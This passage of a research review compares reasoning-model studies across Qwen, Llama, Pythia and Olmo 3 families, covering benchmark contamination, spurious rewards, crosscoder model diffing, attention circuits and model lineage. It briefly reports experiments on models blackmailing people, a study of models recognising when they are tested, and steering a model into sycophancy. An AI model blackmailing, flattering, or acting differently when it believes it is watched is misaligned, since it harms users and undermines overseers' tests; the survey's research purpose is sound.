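Qwen and Llama differ in data, architecture and training, so a comparison alone cannot show which difference causes a gap between them. Gandhi and colleagues changed only the habits in Llama and the gap disappeared, which shows that the habits were enough to make the difference on this game. Their stronger claim, that such habits are necessary for improvement, is based on experiments with two 3-billion-parameter models.

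The result also suggests why Venhoff and colleagues' revised hybrids did best with Qwen2.5 base models. Those models may already have checked their work and backtracked unusually often, so reinforcement learning would have had less to add.

### Completing problems from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation for the random-reward results. They suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark problems, and often their solutions, during pretraining.

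To test whether models had memorized benchmark problems, researchers gave them the first part of each problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Shown only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

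The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% of a problem exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of contamination, because a model could not guess the exact wording of half a benchmark, and the ability disappears on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the models.

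Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 2.4%. The comparison is unfair because Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same conditions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better reference. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a right answer to a partial problem doesn't always indicate memory. On AIME 2024, though, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or only the first 40%.

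### A test on new arithmetic

If spurious rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, they should fail on problems the model has never seen. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and, separately, on 700 with ten, keeping 300 more of each for testing.

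The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never reward anything. For the correct-answer condition they used a graded reward:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the true one. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If the true answer is 200 and the model gives 200.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, and earns 0.799.

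With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that worse answers received higher rewards, performance collapsed.

They conclude that the test rules out strong mathematical ability as the reason spurious rewards help Qwen. This conclusion is too strong, because novelty is not the only difference between the new problems and MATH-500. The new problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, so choosing a good method helps little, and writing Python code without running it helps even less.

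Wu and colleagues accept that clipping makes random rewards favour tokens that are already very likely, and they argue that memorised answers have such high probabilities. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, typical probabilities are around 0.5, so random rewards have little effect. But a model can also be very confident because it finds a problem easy. Separating memory from skill would therefore require new problems that the model solves confidently, and the model isn't confident on these long random calculations.

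### What the rival explanations account for

Contamination explains the difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 better than code reasoning does. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised the model's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Code reasoning should help in both years, whereas memorised answers to the 2024 problems would not help with the 2025 ones. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain amounts to three more problems solved.

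Contamination is a weaker explanation for evidence that the model can work out answers. According to Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which a memorised answer could not explain. But the model stopped using code when they told the same problem as a different story, so its habit of using code seems to depend on familiar wording. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the solutions their models produced from partial problems. The pretraining data may have included benchmark problems with worked solutions in code, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

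Prompt format probably accounts for much of the improvement that Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows after training with random rewards. Before any such training, Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% on MATH-500 with the model's official chat format and 72.2% without it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to about 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% that the untrained model reached with a plain prompt. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

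In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the project, Shao's team similarly reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Meaningless placeholder text can therefore raise the score almost as much as training with random rewards. The team says its findings hold across different prompts, but the size of a gain clearly depends on how low the starting score is with a given prompt.

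Later work has not settled the argument. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies to Wu and colleagues that researchers have found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, and that none of its own training questions come from sources on Qwen2.5-Math's published list. This doesn't answer the objection, because memorised test answers can inflate a test score even if the questions used for reinforcement learning are clean.

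*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of research on unreliable rewards, still calls the question open. It describes a third position, that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that random rewards help strong models in general, including some outside the Qwen family. The review notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) further weakens the link to Qwen. In its experiments, OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a standard instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper argues that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. It also found that two starting models changed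 by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards. If this holds up, the effect depends on the state of the model when training starts and on what its prompt brings out, and Qwen2.5-Math happened to be unusually responsive in 2025.

### Contamination and research on reasoning traces

Wu and colleagues ran the same completion test on Qwen3. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters reproduced the rest exactly in 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of cases. The post-trained versions did so in only 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4%. Post-training may have made those models less inclined to continue a text word for word, so the lower figures don't prove that they have forgotten the problems.

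Memorised benchmark problems could affect several of the interpretability results on mathematics, because MATH and AIME 2024 are among the most common benchmarks and most of the R1 distills descend from Qwen2.5. A probe that predicts early in a trace whether an answer is right might partly detect that the model recognises the problem. A hybrid that raises a Qwen base model's score on MATH-500 might partly help it recall solutions. Repeating the experiments on newer problems would make the findings much easier to interpret, though neither possibility makes them wrong.

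Some experimental designs are less vulnerable to contamination. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved only some of the time, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Steering experiments that count backtracking and don't measure accuracy are also less vulnerable.

### A dictionary with separate parts for each model

In all of these cases, researchers noticed that families behaved differently and then looked for the reason. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead starts by comparing the activations of two models to find differences that nobody had thought to test for. Jiralerspong did the work as a fellow at the American AI company Anthropic, where Bricken is a researcher.

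Like the earlier comparison of a base model with its reasoning version, theirs used a crosscoder. Each feature of a crosscoder has a single strength but two directions, one for each model. To see whether a feature belongs mainly to model A, researchers compare the lengths of its directions:

share of A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A feature with length 3 in A and 1 in B has a share of 0.75. A share of 1 would mean that B doesn't use the feature at all.

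A standard crosscoder almost never produces such a feature. Training rewards it for reconstructing both models, so it tends to learn features that help with both. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average share of only 0.89.

Their solution, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. Training then minimises

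(A − reconstruction from A's own and shared features)² + (B − reconstruction from B's own and shared features)²

plus an auxiliary term. A feature reserved for A can't help to reconstruct B, so nothing pushes it to become a compromise between the two.

The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, with up to 5% reserved for individual models in the main version. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match corresponding stretches of text.

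The researchers checked that the shared features connected the models by using them to translate a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) from Llama into Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it flatter users in much the same way as Llama.

The new method reserves space in its dictionary for features exclusive to one model. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. However, a feature's place in the dictionary doesn't prove that the other model lacks the concept.

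They therefore used a second test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and steered both models. Claude rated how similar the models' behaviour was from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The reserved features got an exclusivity score of 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. A high score may still mean only that the linear map translated the feature badly.

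### Political features in Qwen and Llama

One of the features reserved for Qwen3-8B represented text in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it did discuss the massacre when the researchers suppressed this feature. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced strongly pro-government statements. Strengthening a feature for "American exceptionalism" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority.

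Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that suppressing the Llama feature had no notable effect. The Llama experiment shows that the feature can produce nationalist text, but not that it shapes Llama's normal answers. The two findings are therefore less alike than their names suggest, since the Qwen experiment shows that its feature contributes to the model's ordinary behavior.

In five repetitions, the method found the Communist Party feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

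A second comparison paired OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The OpenAI model had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. It produced an inaccurate version of the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" when the feature was suppressed, and refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when the feature was strengthened. The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature that worked like the one in Qwen.

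Anthropic presents the DeepSeek result as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviour in different models. The result is good evidence that the method is consistent, but weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because both positive results come from one model family. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen3-8B model with further training. Researchers could test whether that training changed the feature by comparing the model directly with the Qwen model it came from.

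Each comparison involves only two models, so calling a feature "exclusive" to Llama means only that the method did not match it in Qwen3-8B. The feature may be missing from other American models and present in other Chinese ones. Anthropic says the method can't determine where a feature came from. Developers could have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model could have picked it up from its data.

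### What one family can establish

Results from one model family are enough to show that something is possible. Qwen2.5-Math's benchmark score can rise by 20 points without any useful reward, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a training method works. One model is also enough to support a claim about that model, provided the researchers intervene on the proposed cause, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did by suppressing the Communist Party feature.

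A result from one model family isn't enough to support a claim about reasoning models or reinforcement learning in general. Adding more models helps only if they have different origins. Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B and the Qwen-14B distill, for example, all build on one developer's pretraining, so they could share the same tendencies and memorised problems. Failing to find an effect in Llama doesn't show that it is unique to Qwen either, since a different prompt or a little fine-tuning can change how Llama responds.

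The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. If random rewards raise the score as much as the new method does, the gain is not evidence that the method works. Random directions serve as the same kind of control in steering experiments.

The best control for contamination is a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers can search that data for a given problem, whereas they can only infer what Qwen has memorised from how it completes the problem.

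## The same questions asked of Pythia and of Qwen

Few experiments study the same question in both older and recent models, which is necessary to show whether researchers needed the recent ones. Comparing Qwen with Llama or OLMo can show only that a result depends on one recent family.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in Pythia

Pythia doesn't write reasoning traces like R1's, but a prompt can encourage it to solve a problem step by step. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) studied what such a prompt changes inside Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave the models GSM8K problems in two prompt formats, one with three worked solutions before the problem and one with the problem alone. They recorded the layer 2 residual stream at the last token of the prompt and trained a separate SAE for each combination of model and prompt format.

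They then copied the strengths of some features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them, let the model continue, and measured

change = log P(correct answer, after copying) − log P(correct answer, before copying)

In Pythia-2.8B, copying the two features that differed most between the runs raised this log-probability by more than 2.5 with a smaller dictionary and 3.2 with a larger one. In Pythia-70M, copying features lowered it by up to about 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting creates useful internal structure only in a large enough model.

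If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 3.2 multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 25. Even so, an answer that started at one in 100,000 would only reach one in 4,000. The experiment measures these probabilities, not how many problems the model solves.

Randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. A less interesting possible explanation is that some of the copying may have been close to arbitrary. The team trained the two dictionaries separately and describes no step for matching their entries, so the 50th entry in one has no reason to represent the same thing as the 50th entry in the other.

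The abstract's claim of a "clear scale threshold" is also too strong for a comparison of two models. Layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M's six layers but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B's 32. The difference could come from the layer's relative depth as well as model size.

### Prompted and trained reasoning

A model given worked solutions in its prompt imitates their format, but its parameters don't change, so it has nothing to imitate once the examples are removed. DeepSeek's fine-tuning changed the parameters of the R1 distills, so they write long traces and backtrack without any examples in the prompt.

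Chen and colleagues' experiment has less to do with trained reasoning than the paper's title suggests. They collected the activations before Pythia had written anything, so the only chain of thought was in the worked examples, and Pythia had made no mistakes that it could detect and correct.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) is the nearest counterpart in a reasoning model. It trained SAEs on the Qwen-7B distill and compared the model's thinking and non-thinking modes. When the researchers suppressed the most active features in thinking mode, the model wrote longer continuations with more remarks about its own reasoning but less information. The model seems to compensate for the suppression, an effect that can't be observed at the last token of a prompt. But the suppression also disrupted the formatting of answers in both modes, so the doubts about other SAE "reasoning" features apply here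 too.

The older models were inadequate for research on backtracking, but more because of their training than their age. Fine-tuning Pythia on R1's traces would be a fairer test, though an awkward one, since DeepSeek's samples for the distills were on average more than twice as long as Pythia's training sequences.

### Three circuits in both families

Researchers can study circuits for short tasks in either family. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three such circuits in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models: the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, induction heads (which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time), and the circuit for recalling simple facts, such as the capital of France. He argues that circuits are far more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia because of how Qwen2.5's attention works.

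An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it can attend to. It compares the query with the keys to decide how much weight each token gets, then adds up the values with those weights:

output of head i = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

where d is the length of each query and key. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when the model processes long texts. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

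Venkatesh measured concentration by disabling heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counting how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. He ran the factual test twice, once with the facts each model got right and once with only the facts that all three models in its family got right.

| Model | Mary-and-John sentences | Repeated sequences | Facts known to the model | Facts known to the whole family |
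|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The counts use different units. Disabling one set of keys and values in Qwen disables every query head that shares it, which is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. On the Mary-and-John sentences, Pythia-1.4B therefore lost two heads and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost six. For repeated sequences, six Qwen ablations could disable up to 36 of the model's 336 query heads, compared with 22 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B. Counted in query heads, Qwen's advantage disappears on both tasks. It remains large for factual recall, although the Pythia-160M "circuit" for that task includes nearly all of the model's heads (135 of 144).

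Venkatesh also reports that Qwen's circuits are more stable. Qwen's most important head for factual recall was the same in both tests, whereas Pythia-6.9B's changed from one in layer 4 to one in layer 16. But the two tests were much more alike for Qwen. The 230 facts that all three Qwen models recalled made up 70–86% of each model's total. In Pythia, the 84 shared facts made up 24% of the facts the largest model recalled and 32% for the middle one. For the smallest Pythia model they made up 92%, and its count didn't change either.

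Removing attention in the first layer of the two larger Qwen models cut factual accuracy by 97.2% and 92.8%. Disabling heads in other layers did no comparable harm, which shows that not every ablation breaks the model. The first layer may still prepare the input for nearly everything the model does, which would make it a general bottleneck rather than a circuit for facts.

Venkatesh acknowledges that he can't fully separate attention type from training. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) lists other design differences between the families: the type of feed-forward network, the way activations are normalised, the vocabulary (about 151,000 tokens in Qwen), and the order of operations within a layer. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward network work in parallel from the same input. In Qwen, the feed-forward network comes second, and its input includes attention's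 output. Removing the first layer's attention therefore changes the input to that layer's feed-forward network in Qwen but not in Pythia, which could help to explain the bottleneck without reference to grouped queries. The factual prompts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen.

Venkatesh himself says that the controlled experiment would train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. He also claims that Qwen's factual circuits change abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but he reports the number of ablations the smallest model needs as eight in the text and one in the table. Architecture doesn't change every result. In *Scalar Smoothness*, a score for predicting how sensitive each layer is worked on Qwen2.5 much as it had on Pythia.

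### What Pythia's data and checkpoints made possible

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers see when a mechanism appears during training, and its public data lets them look for the text it could have come from. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish base models and finished ones but not the training data, so outsiders can compare models before and after post-training but can't see what happened during it.

Researchers still use Pythia. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studies how context shifts a model's representation of a word, and finds that the pattern of shifts in one model helps to predict the shifts in others. Its 23 base models include Pythia, but only as an "older-generation reference". Qwen2.5 is the main family because it comes in six suitable sizes. The analyses of capability leave out Pythia because the researchers had no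 scores for it on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

Checkpoints are also of little use if the model never learns the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how models learn to use labelled examples in a prompt. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints, so its checkpoints could not show the order in which the parts of the circuit form. The order was visible in Ai2's OLMo 2 models, which could copy a repeated label from the earliest checkpoint tested and later learned to hold back when no label was repeated. The last ability, choosing a label by the kind of item it belonged to, appeared after about 630 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and never appeared in the 1-billion-parameter one.

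### Olmo 3 as a fully open reasoning model

Ai2's next model family combines public training data with long reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, for which Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens of more selective data that included reasoning traces, and then trained them on long documents. It turned the resulting base models into a reasoning version called Think, an Instruct version that answers directly, and RL-Zero versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, as R1-Zero was.

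The updated 32-billion-parameter Think model is good enough at mathematics to stand in for the models researchers usually study. In Ai2's own tests it scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, against 80.8% for Qwen3-32B and 70.3% for the R1 distill of the same size. It was weaker on the science questions in GPQA, scoring 57.5% against 67.3% for Qwen3-32B and 61.8% for the distill. Ai2 also removed overlaps between the RL-Zero questions and the earlier training data, partly in response to the random-reward results on Qwen.

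Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used these checkpoints to find out when a model starts to write "wait":

| Olmo 3 7B | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After midtraining | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 84.9% | 12.68 |
| Think | 91.0% | 4.52 |

"Wait" first appears in midtraining, when Ai2 added reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then multiplies its frequency. A model that solves almost nothing has little occasion to write "wait", so the first row alone would be weak evidence. But Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times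 per 1,000 tokens. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. This fits the suspicion that R1-Zero's reward amplified a behavior that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had. It also helps explain why Venhoff and colleagues' most successful hybrids, which used Open-Reasoner-Zero models, involved so little backtracking.

Kou and colleagues also tested what the word signals. They gave models a correct partial solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. They calculated

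d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. If the words follow 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, d′ is about 1.1. Rates of 80% and 40% give the same d′, because the model is writing the words more readily without distinguishing errors any better. Olmo's RL-Zero training changed both things: the words became better at separating errors from correct steps, and the model also used them more freely.

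All of this evidence comes from the models' outputs rather than their activations, and it identifies the stage of training when the word appeared but not the documents responsible. With Olmo, researchers can search the midtraining data, or repeat midtraining without the reasoning traces to see whether a backtracking direction still forms. Training the original 32-billion-parameter Think model cost about $2.75 million at market prices, but Ai2 released a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining data for cheaper experiments.

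Researchers can't take the same inquiry far with Qwen. The Qwen3 base models that Kou and colleagues tested almost never write "wait", while all four Qwen3.5 base models write it about one to two times per 1,000 tokens. The obvious explanation is that Alibaba added reasoning traces to the training data, but nobody outside the company can check this.

### Interpretability studies on Olmo 3

Most published work on Olmo 3's checkpoints is still about subjects other than reasoning traces. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. They reasoned that if a model stores each fact once, it should be able to use that fact in every format it has mastered. For example, a model that can name the capital of France in an open question, and can generally handle multiple-choice questions, should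 also get the multiple-choice version right. In 47.9% of 1,031 tests, the model still couldn't use the fact in the other format by the expected checkpoint. The researchers also found separate sets of heads and neurons for the same fact in different formats, but they examined OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models for this, rather than Olmo 3.

Other studies do read Olmo 3's activations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes on 20 pretraining checkpoints. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), on whether models recognise when they are being tested, compared probe directions and steering across the base model, two intermediate stages and the finished Think model, at both sizes. The same design would suit studies of backtracking or confidence directions well.

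Olmo 3 has no ideal baseline without reasoning training. The base model was already trained on reasoning traces, and Ai2 built the Instruct model from an early stage of Think, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is cleaner, but it can solve hardly any competition problems. Alibaba offers no equivalent checkpoint for Qwen3.

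A single open family also provides only one training run at each size. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tracked a measure of internal representations through the training of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, both fully open models. The measure fell in Olmo and rose in Apertus, perhaps partly because the checkpoints cover different kinds of training stage. Researchers who looked only at Olmo could easily have mistaken the fall for a general rule.

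## Whether concentration has only moved

Researchers had to track both Olmo 3 and Apertus to notice that the same measure fell in the first and rose in the second. Research on reasoning traces can catch such a difference only if it uses models that are really distinct, and names are a poor guide to that. For example, the Qwen-32B distill of R1 and QwQ-32B come from different companies, but both began as Qwen2.5-32B.

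### Counting lineages

A model's lineage is the base model it descends from, whoever fine-tuned it. One way to measure how concentrated a set of models is starts by grouping them by the developer of their base model. Then

effective number of lineages = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one developer's share of the models. Four developers with equal shares give 4. If one developer has 90% of the models and another has 10%, the result is only about 1.2, because the second adds little variety. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is.

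*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* used Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and the Qwen-32B distill of R1. Three organisations released these models, but Alibaba made the base models for two of them. The shares by base-model developer are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective number of developers is 1 / (4/9 + 1/9), or 1.8.

Grouping by developer is a judgement, because Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are separately trained models and a stricter reading of "lineage" would put the number back at 3. But Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write some of Qwen3's training data. When Cheng and colleagues used the confidence direction to change how often a model backtracks, it also worked best at nearly the same layer in Qwen3 (47) and the distill (46), compared with layer 23 in Olmo. They tested only one model from outside the Qwen family, so they can't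 show that lineage explains the similarity.

Another of their results divides the models differently. The strength of the confidence direction was related to stopping in Qwen3 and Olmo but not in the distill, the only one of the three not trained with reinforcement learning. A shared base model is therefore only one source of similarity, and the effective number does not measure the others.

### The main experiments compared

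The table below applies the measure to twelve experiments from the earlier sections. Most were chosen because they used R1, its distills or Qwen, so they are not a representative sample of the field. The table leaves out studies that set out to compare model families, such as those by Shao and Gandhi. When a study paired a base model with a reasoning model trained from it, the pair counts once.

| Experiment | Models studied | Lineages and their developers | Effective number | Main result in more than one lineage? |
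|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues, backtracking vectors | three R1 distills | Qwen (Alibaba) 2, Llama (Meta) 1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Ward and colleagues, direction from a base model | Llama-3.1-8B with its R1 distill | Llama (Meta) 1 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 2026 hybrids | four R1 distills, QwQ-32B, four Open-Reasoner-Zero models | Qwen (Alibaba) 8, Llama (Meta) 1 | 1.2 | no |
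| Goodfire, SAE features | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) 1 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Galichin and colleagues, SAE features | Llama-8B distill, Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama (Meta) 2 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, tests of SAE features | four Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-8B distill | Gemma (Google) 4, Llama (Meta) 2 | 1.8 | yes |
| Bogdan and colleagues, sentence resampling | Qwen-14B and Llama-8B distills | Qwen (Alibaba) 1, Llama (Meta) 1 | 2.0 | yes |
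| Macar and colleagues, blackmail | R1, two Qwen models, a Llama-based NVIDIA model | Qwen (Alibaba) 2, DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) 1, Llama (Meta) 1 | 2.7 | averaged over models |
| Zhang and colleagues, reasoning-focus heads | three R1 distills | Qwen (Alibaba) 2, Llama (Meta) 1 | 1.8 | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, correctness probes | QwQ-32B, five R1 distills | Qwen (Alibaba) 4, Llama (Meta) 2 | 1.8 | yes |
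| Boppana and colleagues, early answers | R1, gpt-oss-120b, four Qwen distills | Qwen (Alibaba) 4, DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) 1, gpt-oss (OpenAI) 1 | 2.0 | yes |
| Cheng and colleagues, confidence direction | Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen-32B distill | Qwen (Alibaba) 2, Olmo (Ai2) 1 | 1.8 | yes |

If each experiment counts equally and its weight is divided among its models, Alibaba's base models account for about 44% of the total, Meta's for 35% and DeepSeek's for 12%. Google, Ai2 and OpenAI share the rest. The effective number of developers for the whole table is 3.0. It falls to 2.7 if each model counts equally instead, because the 2026 hybrids add eight Qwen models at once.

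No comparable figure exists for the earlier period. If researchers had used only GPT-2 and Pythia, equally often, the effective number of models would have been 2. They also used a few other models, so the real figure could have been higher. A table of twelve chosen studies can't show whether 3.0 is an improvement.

The current figure also depends heavily on the Llama models and is 2.0 without them. Nearly all of the Llama models in the table descend from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) called Llama's future uncertain and mentioned reports that Meta would turn to proprietary models. If researchers replace these Llama models with newer Qwen ones, the variety in the table will shrink.

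Even 3.0 overstates how different the models are, because it doesn't account for training after pretraining. Every experiment in the table includes R1 or one of its distills, which together make up at least 28 of the 46 models. This is partly because of how the table was chosen. But all the distills were trained on the same set of about 800,000 samples, so a Qwen distill and a Llama distill share a teacher even though their base models differ.

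### Which results held in more than one lineage

Results found in both a Qwen distill and a Llama distill may not hold for models that learned to reason in another way, because both distills could have picked up the same habits from the traces of their shared teacher, R1. In both, backtracking vectors worked, and plans and doubts mattered more than calculations. Both also contained the reasoning-focus heads and the information about correctness. These results probably hold for R1's distills generally. The correctness probes also worked in QwQ-32B, which DeepSeek did not make, but QwQ is another Qwen model.

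Two 2026 studies are more convincing because they include reasoning models from outside the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. For both R1 and gpt-oss, Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer to easy questions much earlier than a text monitor could, though the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller in gpt-oss.

The confidence result is similar. In all three models, at least half of the answer proposals in the middle of a trace came just before a word such as "Wait" or "But", compared with about 2% or fewer of the final proposals. Steering with the confidence direction strongly changed the probability of such a word in each model. Cheng and colleagues also found that the direction stayed much the same when they asked for confidence as a number from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high".

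Olmo is still not a completely independent test. Ai2 included reasoning traces in its midtraining data, and if other companies' models generated them, Olmo may have learned some of the same habits. Researchers can check this because the data is public.

Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning feature in either Gemma or Llama models. Only the Llama distill was trained to reason at length, so their negative result for reasoning models comes from one lineage.

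Some results did not hold when researchers tested another model family. Distillation was associated with more concentrated receiver heads in Qwen but not in Llama. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math far more than they helped most other models. The revised hybrids worked well only with certain models derived from Qwen2.5, though the single Llama pair also differed in its reasoning training.

Several other findings come from a single lineage in the studies described here. Ward and colleagues found a useful backtracking direction in one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Goodfire reported that steering works only after the model's opening phrase, based on R1 alone, and Galichin and colleagues' features come only from Llama descendants. Macar and colleagues tested several lineages on blackmail, but only a Qwen distill on hints and only Qwen3-8B on hiring decisions. Ward's experiment would be one of the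 easiest to repeat in another lineage, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have published both the base model and the reasoning model for several Qwen pairs.

### Base models that Alibaba did not release

Ward's method needs a base model, and Alibaba doesn't always release one. It didn't release one for Qwen3-32B, one of the three models in the confidence study. Outside researchers can look for a confidence direction in the base models of Olmo 3 and the Qwen-32B distill, but they can't test whether Qwen3-32B had one before its reasoning training.

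Later releases have been inconsistent:

| Release | Base model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, by March 2026 | released |
| Qwen3.5, February and March 2026 | released for at least four of eight models |
| Qwen3.6, April 2026 | none in the official collection |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | unconfirmed |
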